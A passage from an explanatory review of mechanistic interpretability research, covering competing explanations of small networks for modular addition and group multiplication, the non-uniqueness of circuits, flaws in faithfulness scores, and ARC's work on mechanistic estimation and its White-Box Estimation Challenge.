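Clock maps every pair with the same sum to the same point, while Pizza maps these pairs to points along a line through the centre. The regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza. Opposite numbers such as 1 and 7 average to the centre, which lies on every line, so their sum can't be recovered from this circle. The score for an answer c is cos(w(a+b−c)) in Clock and |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)) in Pizza, so only Pizza's scores depend on the difference between the inputs.

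Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the algorithms apart. They compared a standard transformer with one whose attention is always equal:

| Measurement | Equal attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to either input's embedding has the same effect on a logit. It should be close to 100% in Pizza, which adds the two points before doing anything else. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference, and it should be low in Pizza.

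They also kept only one circle of the embeddings at a time. The equal-attention network then failed completely at certain differences between the two inputs, as expected if it uses Pizza, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Pizza's formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the equal-attention network's logits, but Clock's formula still accounted for 75%, so a fairly good fit is weak evidence that a network uses a given algorithm.

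Zhong and colleagues mixed equal and learned attention in different proportions to see what determines which algorithm a network learns. Networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of learned attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch, perhaps because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Some networks may use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. Many fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Zhong and colleagues left the non-circular algorithms for future work.

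### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you identify a number modulo 15 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. For example, the numbers with remainder 2 after division by 3 are 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, and those with remainder 4 after division by 5 are 4, 9 and 14. Only 14 is in both lists, which are called cosets.

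A prime modulus has no smaller factors, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, which are groups of numbers close together on one of the network's circles. With 13 numbers and a frequency of 5, the order around the circle is 0, 8, 3, 11, 6, 1, 9, 4, 12, 7, 2, 10, 5, so the group around 0 is 5, 0 and 8. With a frequency of 1, the group around 0 is 12, 0 and 1, and only 0 is in both groups. In the abstract algorithm, each frequency narrows the answer down to one such group, and the output weights combine the groups.

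The evidence covers both kinds of transformer and networks without attention, with one to four layers. Most first-layer neurons receive little more than one wave in a and one in b, both with the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves usually left accuracy unchanged, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. McCracken and colleagues also prove that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed to separate the right answer from the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number in trained networks grew the same way. When the modulus was 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that share a factor with 66, which give exact cosets.

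A template this general will fit many networks, and it doesn't predict whether the scores depend on a − b, which distinguishes Clock from Pizza. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the pure Clock representation does not arise in practice. They applied PCA to the inputs of all the neurons with the same frequency in each of the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two components accounted for over 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as expected if the network averages, whereas Clock would give a ring. In hundreds of newly trained networks, they also recorded which pair of numbers activates each neuron most, and the patterns for equal and learned attention were almost the same. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side had a different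 shape, which needed four dimensions.

This is good evidence that the standard transformer mostly averages too. But the two published networks still differ in their gradients and logits, and Nanda and colleagues had found attention heads that multiply waves in a by waves in b. These products could affect the logits while accounting for little of the variance. So whether the two networks use one algorithm or two depends partly on how detailed we want the explanation to be.

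### Two readings of a shuffled deck

A similar dispute concerns networks that learn to multiply in a finite group. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the six ways to shuffle three cards. Doing two shuffles in a row always has the same result as a single shuffle from the set. The network receives two shuffles, a and b, and must output their product ab, which means b followed by a. The order matters, unlike in addition.

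Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained such networks through representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each operation, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. The six shuffles correspond to the six ways to rotate or reflect an equilateral triangle onto itself, each of which is a 2 × 2 matrix. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

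1. Look up the matrices for a and b.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for ab.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply by the matrix that undoes c and add up the diagonal entries. This sum, the trace, is the logit.

For the right answer, the final product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so Clock is a special case.

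Chughtai and colleagues' main network learned the 120 shuffles of five cards. Its embedding matrices had a rank of only 17 out of a possible 120, exactly what two particular representations need (4 × 4 + 1). When they replaced the neurons with entries from the predicted matrices, the loss fell by 70%. Networks that started from different random weights often used different representations. Chughtai and colleagues therefore think that networks share a general algorithm, but that studying one network isn't enough to know the details of another.

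Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and came to a different conclusion. For shuffles, one example of a coset is the set of all shuffles that move the card in one given position to another given position. Suppose two neurons check whether ab moves the card in position 1 to position 3. This happens if b moves the card to the position from which a fills position 3:

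| Position in between | Input if b moves the card there | Input if a fills position 3 from there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 |

The two inputs cancel only if the positions match. One neuron fires if the sum of the inputs is positive, and the other fires if it is negative. So when either fires, the network can rule out every answer that moves the card from position 1 to position 3. Enough of these checks leave only one answer.

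In 228 networks trained on shuffles of five or six cards, over 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and for most of them this variation was almost zero. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lowered the average loss on five cards from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. This fits the explanation, because one neuron with an absolute value can replace both ReLU neurons. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for a simple representation that only distinguishes odd shuffles from even ones.

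The outputs are little help in choosing between the two explanations. For three cards, compare each possible answer with the right one:

| Answer | Number of such answers | Trace | Cards in the right position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Two cards exchanged | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Every card in the wrong position | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The trace is always one less than the number of cards in the right position, so ranking the answers by trace gives the same order as ranking them by the number of shared cosets.

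### Combining the two explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each research team had noticed something true about the same neurons. A small set of vectors, which the representation's matrices only rearrange among themselves, connects the teams' findings. For three cards, these are the vectors b₁, b₂ and b₃ from the centre of the triangle to its corners. All the shuffles that move a given corner to the same place have the same effect on its vector, which explains the cosets. The vectors belong to a single representation, which explains what Chughtai and colleagues saw.

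The network has at least one neuron for each pair of vectors, and together these neurons give an answer the score

−Σ (bᵢ · Mbⱼ) ReLU(r·bᵢ − r·bⱼ)

Here r is a learned vector, and M is a matrix that compares the answer with the two inputs and is the identity when the answer is right. If the corners are at distance 1 and r·b₁, r·b₂ and r·b₃ are 1, 0 and −1, the right answer scores 2 and the other five score 0.5, 0.5, −1, −1 and −1. The network gets the right result without calculating the product of the two matrices as a separate step.

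This account also explains why the networks in Chughtai and colleagues' work learn one representation of the five-card shuffles much more often than another, even though both have the same number of dimensions. The more common one needs only five vectors and so 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. Of 100 networks trained on five cards, the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45, but it guaranteed nothing for about half. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them. A proof can fail even when the explanation is right, because the program may overestimate the errors caused by whatever the explanation leaves out. But Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 45 of the networks departed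 from the new explanation, so some may have learned a different algorithm or an imperfect version of this one.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset explanation could not apply. The results went in the same direction as before, so those interventions were too weak to confirm that explanation. The original dispute was thus mostly between two incomplete descriptions of one mechanism. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) also treats the two descriptions as unified. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on any group, but they have not tested groups between the simplest case, addition modulo a prime, and the full set of shuffles.

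### Listing every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. One algorithm could compute "A or B" and "not both", then check that both results are true. Another could compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check whether either is true.

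Méloux and colleagues searched in two ways. They first ran every possible circuit by itself, kept those that gave all the right answers, and listed the logic gates that each neuron could represent. They then looked for groups of neurons that matched the steps of the two algorithms above under every interchange intervention, the same kind of swap that distributed alignment search uses.

| What they counted | Number that passed |
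|---|---|
| Circuits with perfect accuracy | 85 |
| Interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Perfect alignments for the two algorithms | 159 |

There are so many interpretations partly because a neuron's values don't come with labels. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of its two inputs, A and B, are true. The neuron computes "A or B" if we count both 1 and 2 as "true", and "A and B" if we count only 2.

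When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

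These numbers exaggerate how many different algorithms there are. The two labels for the neuron above describe the same activations, and XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so perfect accuracy is a weak test. A circuit that works alone may also leave out parts that matter in the full network, which is why Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for completeness as well as faithfulness. The alignments are more worrying because both algorithms passed every intervention despite having different intermediate steps. Interchange interventions can therefore fail to identify an algorithm even when researchers try all of them and avoid the flexible nonlinear maps that can align almost any algorithm with a network.

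Some evidence suggests that language models have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour, because a large network contains so many possible circuits that some very different ones produce nearly the same output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports such circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and finds that they implement the same mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that reasonable changes to the analysis also give different circuits, but that these are not interchangeable. So we can't assume that two circuits for one behaviour implement the same mechanism.

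*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Setting activations to zero and replacing them with values from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

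Méloux and colleagues describe two possible responses. One is to accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the network, as physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The other is to insist on a single explanation and look for stricter criteria. Choosing the smallest circuit would not be enough, because several may be equally small, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest combining several kinds of test and requiring an explanation to cover all of a network's internal states, with a reason given for any it leaves out. But they concede that finding a unique explanation may be impossible.

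The first response is reasonable as long as the competing explanations give the same results for whatever we want to use them for, but they may not. For example, the two formulas for the larger of two numbers predict the same outputs, but they imply different effects from editing the network.

### Comparing networks without interpreting them

It may be easier to establish that two networks work in the same way than to establish how either works. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test, Congruity, works as follows:

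1. Make variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm the same.
2. Take one variant of the first network. Check whether its activations are closer to those of another variant of that network or to those of a variant of the second.
3. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat many times.

The distance depends on how well linear maps can turn each set of activations into the other. If the networks share an interpretation, variants of the same network should be closer than variants of different networks about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If variants of the same network are always closer, the score is 0.

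Sun and Toneva also prove two bounds. Let D be the distance between two interpretations, measured between their sets of possible implementations, and let d be the distance between the two networks' activations:

(d − e)/(L + 1) ≤ D ≤ d + κ₁ + κ₂ + e′

The terms e and e′ include both the error from summarising each network by its activations and the difference between the networks' outputs. L is the most that a small change to a circuit can change the activations, relative to the size of the change to the circuit. κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation can vary. Similar activations therefore guarantee similar interpretations only if each interpretation is fairly specific. An interpretation such as "somehow compute the right answer" has so many implementations that the upper bound would be useless.

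They first tried the test on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged only 0.01. The score therefore seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are, as well as whether they are the same.

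On the task with Mary and John, the GPT-2 models scored high with one another, and so did Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but the average score between the two families was 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. If the result holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to a large one. But models in the same family share an architecture and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differ. The experiment with hand-written algorithms is more convincing because networks with the same algorithm had different architectures.

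Sun and Toneva also compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it names a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48 for tokens in general and higher for closing brackets and the punctuation that ends a sentence, which depend more on grammar. In language models, though, researchers must find a circuit before they can run the test, so that they know which parts they can change. If they leave out a part that matters, the variants may no longer run the original algorithm.

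## How can a recovered algorithm be scored for correctness and completeness?

Researchers usually check whether a circuit leaves out something important by calculating a faithfulness score. They replace the activations of everything outside the circuit, run the network, and measure how much of the original behaviour remains. A common formula is

(C − A)/(M − A)

where M is the whole model's result, C is the circuit's, and A is the result when they replace every part. If the average logit gap between the right and wrong answers is 4 for the model, 3 for the circuit and 0 with everything replaced, the score is 0.75. The 0.96 that Nikankin and colleagues reported for the arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B is on this scale.

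Averaging the gap over prompts can hide a circuit's errors. If the model's gap averages 4, a circuit with a gap of 8 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half would get a perfect score of 1. Some researchers therefore use the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the model's. KL divergence is never negative, so errors on different prompts can't cancel out.

### How the replacement changes the score

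Suppose a circuit contains a neuron that computes ReLU(s + c), and the network answers "yes" if the result is above 2. The term s comes from inside the circuit and is 1 when the correct answer is yes and −1 when it is no. The term c comes from outside the circuit and is always 2. The neuron therefore outputs 3 when the correct answer is yes and 1 when it is no, so the network is always right.

Replacing c with its average or its value on another prompt changes nothing, because both are 2. Replacing it with zero lowers the neuron's output to 1 or 0, so the network always answers "no". The same circuit can therefore look perfect or useless, depending on what replaces c. It isn't obvious which result is fairer, since c carries no information about the answer but the neuron doesn't work without it.

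Resampling can also cause errors. If c varied with the length of the prompt and s varied to match, a value from a longer prompt could push the neuron across the threshold.

### Networks with known mechanisms

Researchers can check scoring methods on networks whose mechanism is known in advance. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. The correct circuit is then certain, but compiled weights look little like those produced by training. InterpBench, from 2024, provides small transformers trained by gradient descent to respond to interchange interventions as a chosen algorithm would. Their weights are more realistic, and researchers still know which parts should matter.

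The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on four tasks and five models. Half of it tests methods for finding circuits. The best ones either estimate each connection's effect from gradients or learn which connections to keep. The other half tests methods for locating a variable of a proposed algorithm. Distributed alignment search did best, and sparse autoencoder latents did no better than individual neurons. This comparison somewhat favours alignment search, because it trains on examples of the variable and autoencoders don't.

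MIB makes methods easier to compare, but most of its models are ordinary language models whose true circuits are unknown. Its circuit scores for those models measure faithfulness, so they have the same limitations as other faithfulness scores.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Geng and colleagues tested whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits. They used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in pretrained language models, including the task with Mary and John. They gave each circuit two scores:

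- Faithfulness, from the KL divergence on 100 prompts.
- Behaviour, which is usually how often the circuit gives the same answer as the whole model, mistakes included, on 100 other prompts. Here they always replaced outside signals with values from other prompts.

They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with worse behaviour has better faithfulness. They compared only circuits of the same size, since a larger circuit might do better just because it contains more of the model.

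They began with circuits that earlier researchers had published or built in, and swapped some of the parts for others. When they used resampling for both scores, faithfulness misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of the pairs of altered circuits, depending on the task. The rate could be much higher with other replacements. On a task where the model must complete a range of years with a later year, it rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zeros, which is about what random guessing would give. The circuits that faithfulness wrongly favoured there were worse by an average of 26 percentage points.

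They then compared circuits from four automatic discovery methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time if patching them has little effect. EAP estimates all the effects at once from gradients, and EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients over several points. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. On the four language-model tasks, the share of misranked pairs was:

| Method | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
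|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Using logit gaps or probabilities instead of the KL divergence made little difference. With resampling, logit gaps misranked 16.4% of all the language-model pairs and probabilities misranked 17.6%, compared with 18.0% for the KL divergence.

In the first column, the misranked circuits were worse by an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the method. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a single answer changes the score by a third of a point. Many of these errors therefore depend on a few answers. The errors with zeros are more serious, since the average loss for Edge-SP was almost 12 points.

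Geng and colleagues suspected that the replaced signals caused the errors, as in the example with c. To check, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error persisted on new prompts and the loss was at least half a point. They restored the original signals on some of the connections outside the circuits, without changing the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs, both on the prompts they had used to choose the connections and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

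This is good evidence that the replacements contribute to the errors. But the researchers tried up to 50 random sets of connections for each pair, which makes a correction easier to find, and they chose pairs that were clear and persistent errors. The 96% is therefore weak evidence about misranked pairs in general.

The measure of behaviour also doesn't test mechanism directly. It replaces the same signals from outside the circuit and compares only the answers. In one InterpBench network, the built-in circuit agreed with the whole network on 97.8% of answers. EAP-IG found 30 different circuits of the same size that averaged 100%, and at most one of them could be the built-in circuit. The known mechanism therefore scored lower than circuits that are at least partly wrong. For a task in which the model completes Python documentation, the published circuit agreed with the model on only 34% of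 answers.

### Proving that a network works

Researchers can use their explanation to prove something about the network without replacing any part of it. Running the network on every possible input proves its accuracy exactly, but requires no understanding of how it works. For a network that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest, this takes about 16.8 million runs. A shorter proof has to use some of the network's structure. For example, if an attention head always attends more to larger numbers, researchers can check that pattern in the weights once instead of checking every combination of inputs.

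In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers that find the largest of several numbers to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. They wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to networks trained from 151 random starting points. They could then score an explanation by the length of its proof and by how close the proven minimum was to the real accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that were more faithful to the network gave minimums closer to the real accuracy. Wu and colleagues later used the same approach to compare the two explanations of networks that multiply permutations.

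The main obstacle to a useful proof is the part of the network that an explanation leaves out. Suppose it leaves out 100 small terms, each of which could change a logit by up to 0.1 in either direction. A proof has to allow for a total error of 10, in case they all have the same sign. If the terms are independent, the total error will usually be around 1 or less. The proof may therefore guarantee almost nothing, and the problem gets worse as errors pass through more layers.

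### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment, has a less strict standard. In its *AlgZoo* (January 2026), an explanation of a trained network is a mechanistic estimate of the network's loss or accuracy. The estimate must come from reasoning about the network's structure, not from running it on examples. Unlike a proof, the estimate can assume that leftover errors are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

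Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, give an example of why this could be useful. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the model's structure implies that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly three million samples, while seeing one catastrophe takes about 10¹⁸. But the estimate depends heavily on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the real probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

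One way to score an estimate is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat because, for a network with 95% accuracy, 1,000 random inputs usually give an estimate within about a percentage point of its true accuracy, and a small network can process them almost instantly. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if it is given suitable advice about the network, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

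The other is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much remains unexplained. A check with two equally likely outcomes adds one bit, and a 1 in 2¹¹ coincidence adds 11 bits. The total includes every surprising fact the explanation relies on, plus any surprise the explanation leaves in the network's accuracy. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights. The idea is that training can account for that much surprise, but an explanation with a higher total has missed some structure.

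Neither score requires a person to understand the explanation. Neyman and colleagues expect explanations of large networks to be written in a formal language, and perhaps to be as long and as hard to read as the network. An algorithm would use these explanations to calculate the estimate.

### Ten parameters

AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The best-studied ones find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a list of activations h, the hidden state:

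h ← ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x)

Here x is the new number, and h starts at zero. After the last number, the logits are W_oh h, with one logit for each position.

The smallest reads two numbers and has two neurons, so the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. After analysing the trained network, ARC wrote a perfect version by hand:

W_hi = (1, −1), W_hh = [−1, 1; 1, −1], W_oh = [1, −1; −1, 1]

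The semicolons separate the rows. On two example inputs, it does the following:

| Step | Input (2, 5) | Input (5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state after the first number | ReLU(2, −2) = (2, 0) | ReLU(5, −5) = (5, 0) |
| Hidden state after the second number | ReLU(−2 + 5, 2 − 5) = (3, 0) | ReLU(−5 + 2, 5 − 2) = (0, 3) |
| Logits | (3, −3) | (−3, 3) |
| Answer | First position | Second position |

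Both answers are right. The network works for any two numbers a and b because ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a. The second step therefore gives ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b), and the logits are b − a and a − b.

The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights don't cancel exactly. The difference between its logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and a₀ and a₁ are positive coefficients that depend on which neurons are active. These coefficients are constant within each of six wedges around the origin of the (x₀, x₁) plane. In four wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the answer is always right. In the other two wedges, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2¹¹.

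That small difference tilts the line where the network changes its answer. The line should be x₀ = x₁, at 45°, but in each of these two wedges it is off by about 1/2¹² of a radian. The inputs come from a normal distribution that is the same in every direction, so the error rate is the share of the full circle between the two lines:

2 × (1/2¹²)/(2π) = 1/(2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the measured error rate. It takes only a few calculations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to get equally close.

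The surprise account comes to about 40 bits:

| What ARC had to check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four wedges | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to one part in 2¹¹ in two wedges | 22 |

The estimate is almost exact, so the measured accuracy adds almost nothing. The Alignment Research Center thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal in those two wedges. Because this match is judged rather than measured, the claim of full understanding is less precise than the 40 bits might suggest. Still, few explanations in the field predict how often a network will fail, and this one does so from the weights alone.

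### From 32 parameters to 432

The analysis of the smallest network goes through the wedges one by one. Going through the regions of a deeper network this way wouldn't explain it well, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. Checking them all would soon take more bits than the weights contain and more computation than sampling.

The next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries in its weights to avoid checking every region separately. Their estimates of its accuracy are roughly as efficient as sampling. They believe they understand the network "more-or-less" fully, but they are less sure of this than they are for the smallest network. They also used what they had learned to write a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

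The third has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and has 432 parameters. Its accuracy is 95.3%. Here the researchers looked for features, and found small groups of neurons that receive almost nothing from the rest. If we number the neurons from 0 and round the weights, neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far:

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

Neurons 6 and 7 read from this pair, with new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x) and new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x). For a list that begins 3, 1, 5, 2, this gives:

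| Number read | Neuron 2: previous maximum | Neuron 4: increase in the maximum | Neuron 7: distance below the maximum | Neuron 6: the same, leaving out the number just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In the last row, the maximum is 5, so neuron 7 gives 5 − 2 = 3. Neuron 6 leaves out the 5, so its maximum is 3 and it gives 3 − 2 = 1. The outputs differ because neuron 6 leaves out the largest number. This is useful for the task because the second-largest number becomes the maximum. Neuron 1 leaves out the number two places back in the same way.

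ARC's researchers extended this idea to all ten positions and wrote a network with 22 neurons that is right 99% of the time. The trained network has only 16 neurons, and the researchers couldn't match most of them to neurons in their own version, so this result doesn't show that the trained network works the same way. Eleven of the 16 remain unexplained, and most of these are densely connected to the others. The formulas for the other five are approximations, and the researchers didn't work out how the errors add up.

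This work offers a plausible algorithm for the task and good evidence that part of the network computes some of the algorithm's intermediate results. But it doesn't use them to estimate the network's accuracy, so it can't explain why accuracy is 95.3% and not 80%. Explanations of many well-known circuits in language models would also fail to predict accuracy. For example, the account of how GPT-2 small chooses between Mary and John gives little basis for estimating how often the model should choose wrongly.

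### Has anyone met the challenge?

ARC asked other researchers for a method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be right by luck, especially since the network's accuracy is public. ARC therefore suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy considerably, then averaging the method's squared error over many such noisy networks.

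One reader who replied to the post found that four of the neurons closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far (R² = 0.992), with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The reader only partly explained how the network's weights produce this pattern, and hadn't examined the other neurons in detail.

Keane looked at how the network turns its hidden state into a position. After the two largest numbers have appeared, the hidden state moves along a spiral, and the output weights convert its angle into logits for the positions. A smaller offset, with an effective rank of about 2, depends on which of the two numbers came first. Another commenter asked whether Keane could use this to estimate the network's accuracy, which would require deriving these patterns from the weights instead of observing them while the network runs. Keane then worked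 out which neurons stay active at each step, which reduces the remaining steps to a single matrix, but this still didn't produce an estimate competitive with sampling.

Nobody seems to have produced one since. In August 2026, Hilton (2026) still described matching sampling on such networks as surprisingly difficult in the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, and the abstract mentions no solution.

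### Starting with random networks

ARC has made more progress on untrained networks, whose weights are random. It hopes to handle random weights first, then adapt the method to each step of training. Untrained networks contain no algorithm to recover, but trained networks probably keep some of their randomness, and an estimate has to account for it.

ARC's method, cumulant propagation, calculates how a distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer. If a neuron's total input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output after the ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 3,400 inputs to get a typical error of 0.01, but the formula gives it without any sampling. In later layers the distributions are no longer exactly normal and the neurons depend on one another, so the method also tracks statistics that describe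 the non-normality and dependence.

According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026), mechanistic estimation can be faster than sampling by a factor of about n for networks with n neurons per layer and a fixed depth. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same error. For rare events, with about as much computation as N samples take, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. Sampling would usually find no examples of events that rare.

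The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched in late May 2026 to improve the method. Entrants receive the weights of random networks and must estimate the networks' average outputs with limited computation. They may use sampling, although ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid it.

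So far the results depend on the shape of the network:

| Round | Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Methods that did well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 8 | 256 | Apparently cumulant propagation with learned corrections |
| Phase 1 | 32 | 256 | Variations of sampling |
| Phase 2 | 16 | 1,024 | Cumulant propagation reached about tenth place on the public board |

The organisers report the Phase 1 result in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. They made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2 to suit cumulant propagation better. A participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that the gain from ARC's method fell from a factor of 46 in four-layer networks to 1.3 in 32-layer networks. Small errors in the averages neither grew nor shrank from one layer to the next, so they accumulated. The survey covers only published methods, so it leaves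 out the top entrants, who had published nothing.

*Everything we tried* describes 504aldo, in tenth place, as a one-person team that didn't expect to catch the leaders. The public rankings are also provisional, since AIcrowd decides the prizes by rerunning each team's final entry on new networks. The contest therefore doesn't yet support the expectation that mechanistic methods will win on deep networks, even when the networks lack the extra difficulty that training adds.

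### What counts as mechanistic?

These comparisons rely on the term "mechanistic", which ARC defines only informally, so whether an estimate counts as mechanistic is partly a matter of judgement. Its researchers hoped to replace this definition with a formal test. An estimate from n samples has a squared error proportional to 1/n, so the sum of these errors over all n is infinite. They conjectured that a mechanistic method could always reduce the error just enough to make the sum finite. If so, they could have searched for methods with a finite sum, a purely mathematical task that is well suited to AI systems.

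On 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they checked in the proof assistant Lean. Some problems allow the improvement, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula, but others don't. The property wouldn't have been a reliable test anyway, because some refined forms of sampling also have it.

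The counterexample doesn't disprove the matching sampling principle, which requires only a method as good as sampling. Hilton and colleagues consider it a small setback for that principle and a larger one for the hope of finding a simple formal substitute. They spent about a person-year on the work and now think that was too long for a formal problem that AI systems were likely to solve soon. They have since put more effort into conceptual questions.

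## Is full recovery still the aim?

ARC wants to account for everything a network does, but so far it has managed this only for very small networks. Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic once had a similar ambition for large language models, but both have since changed their priorities.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

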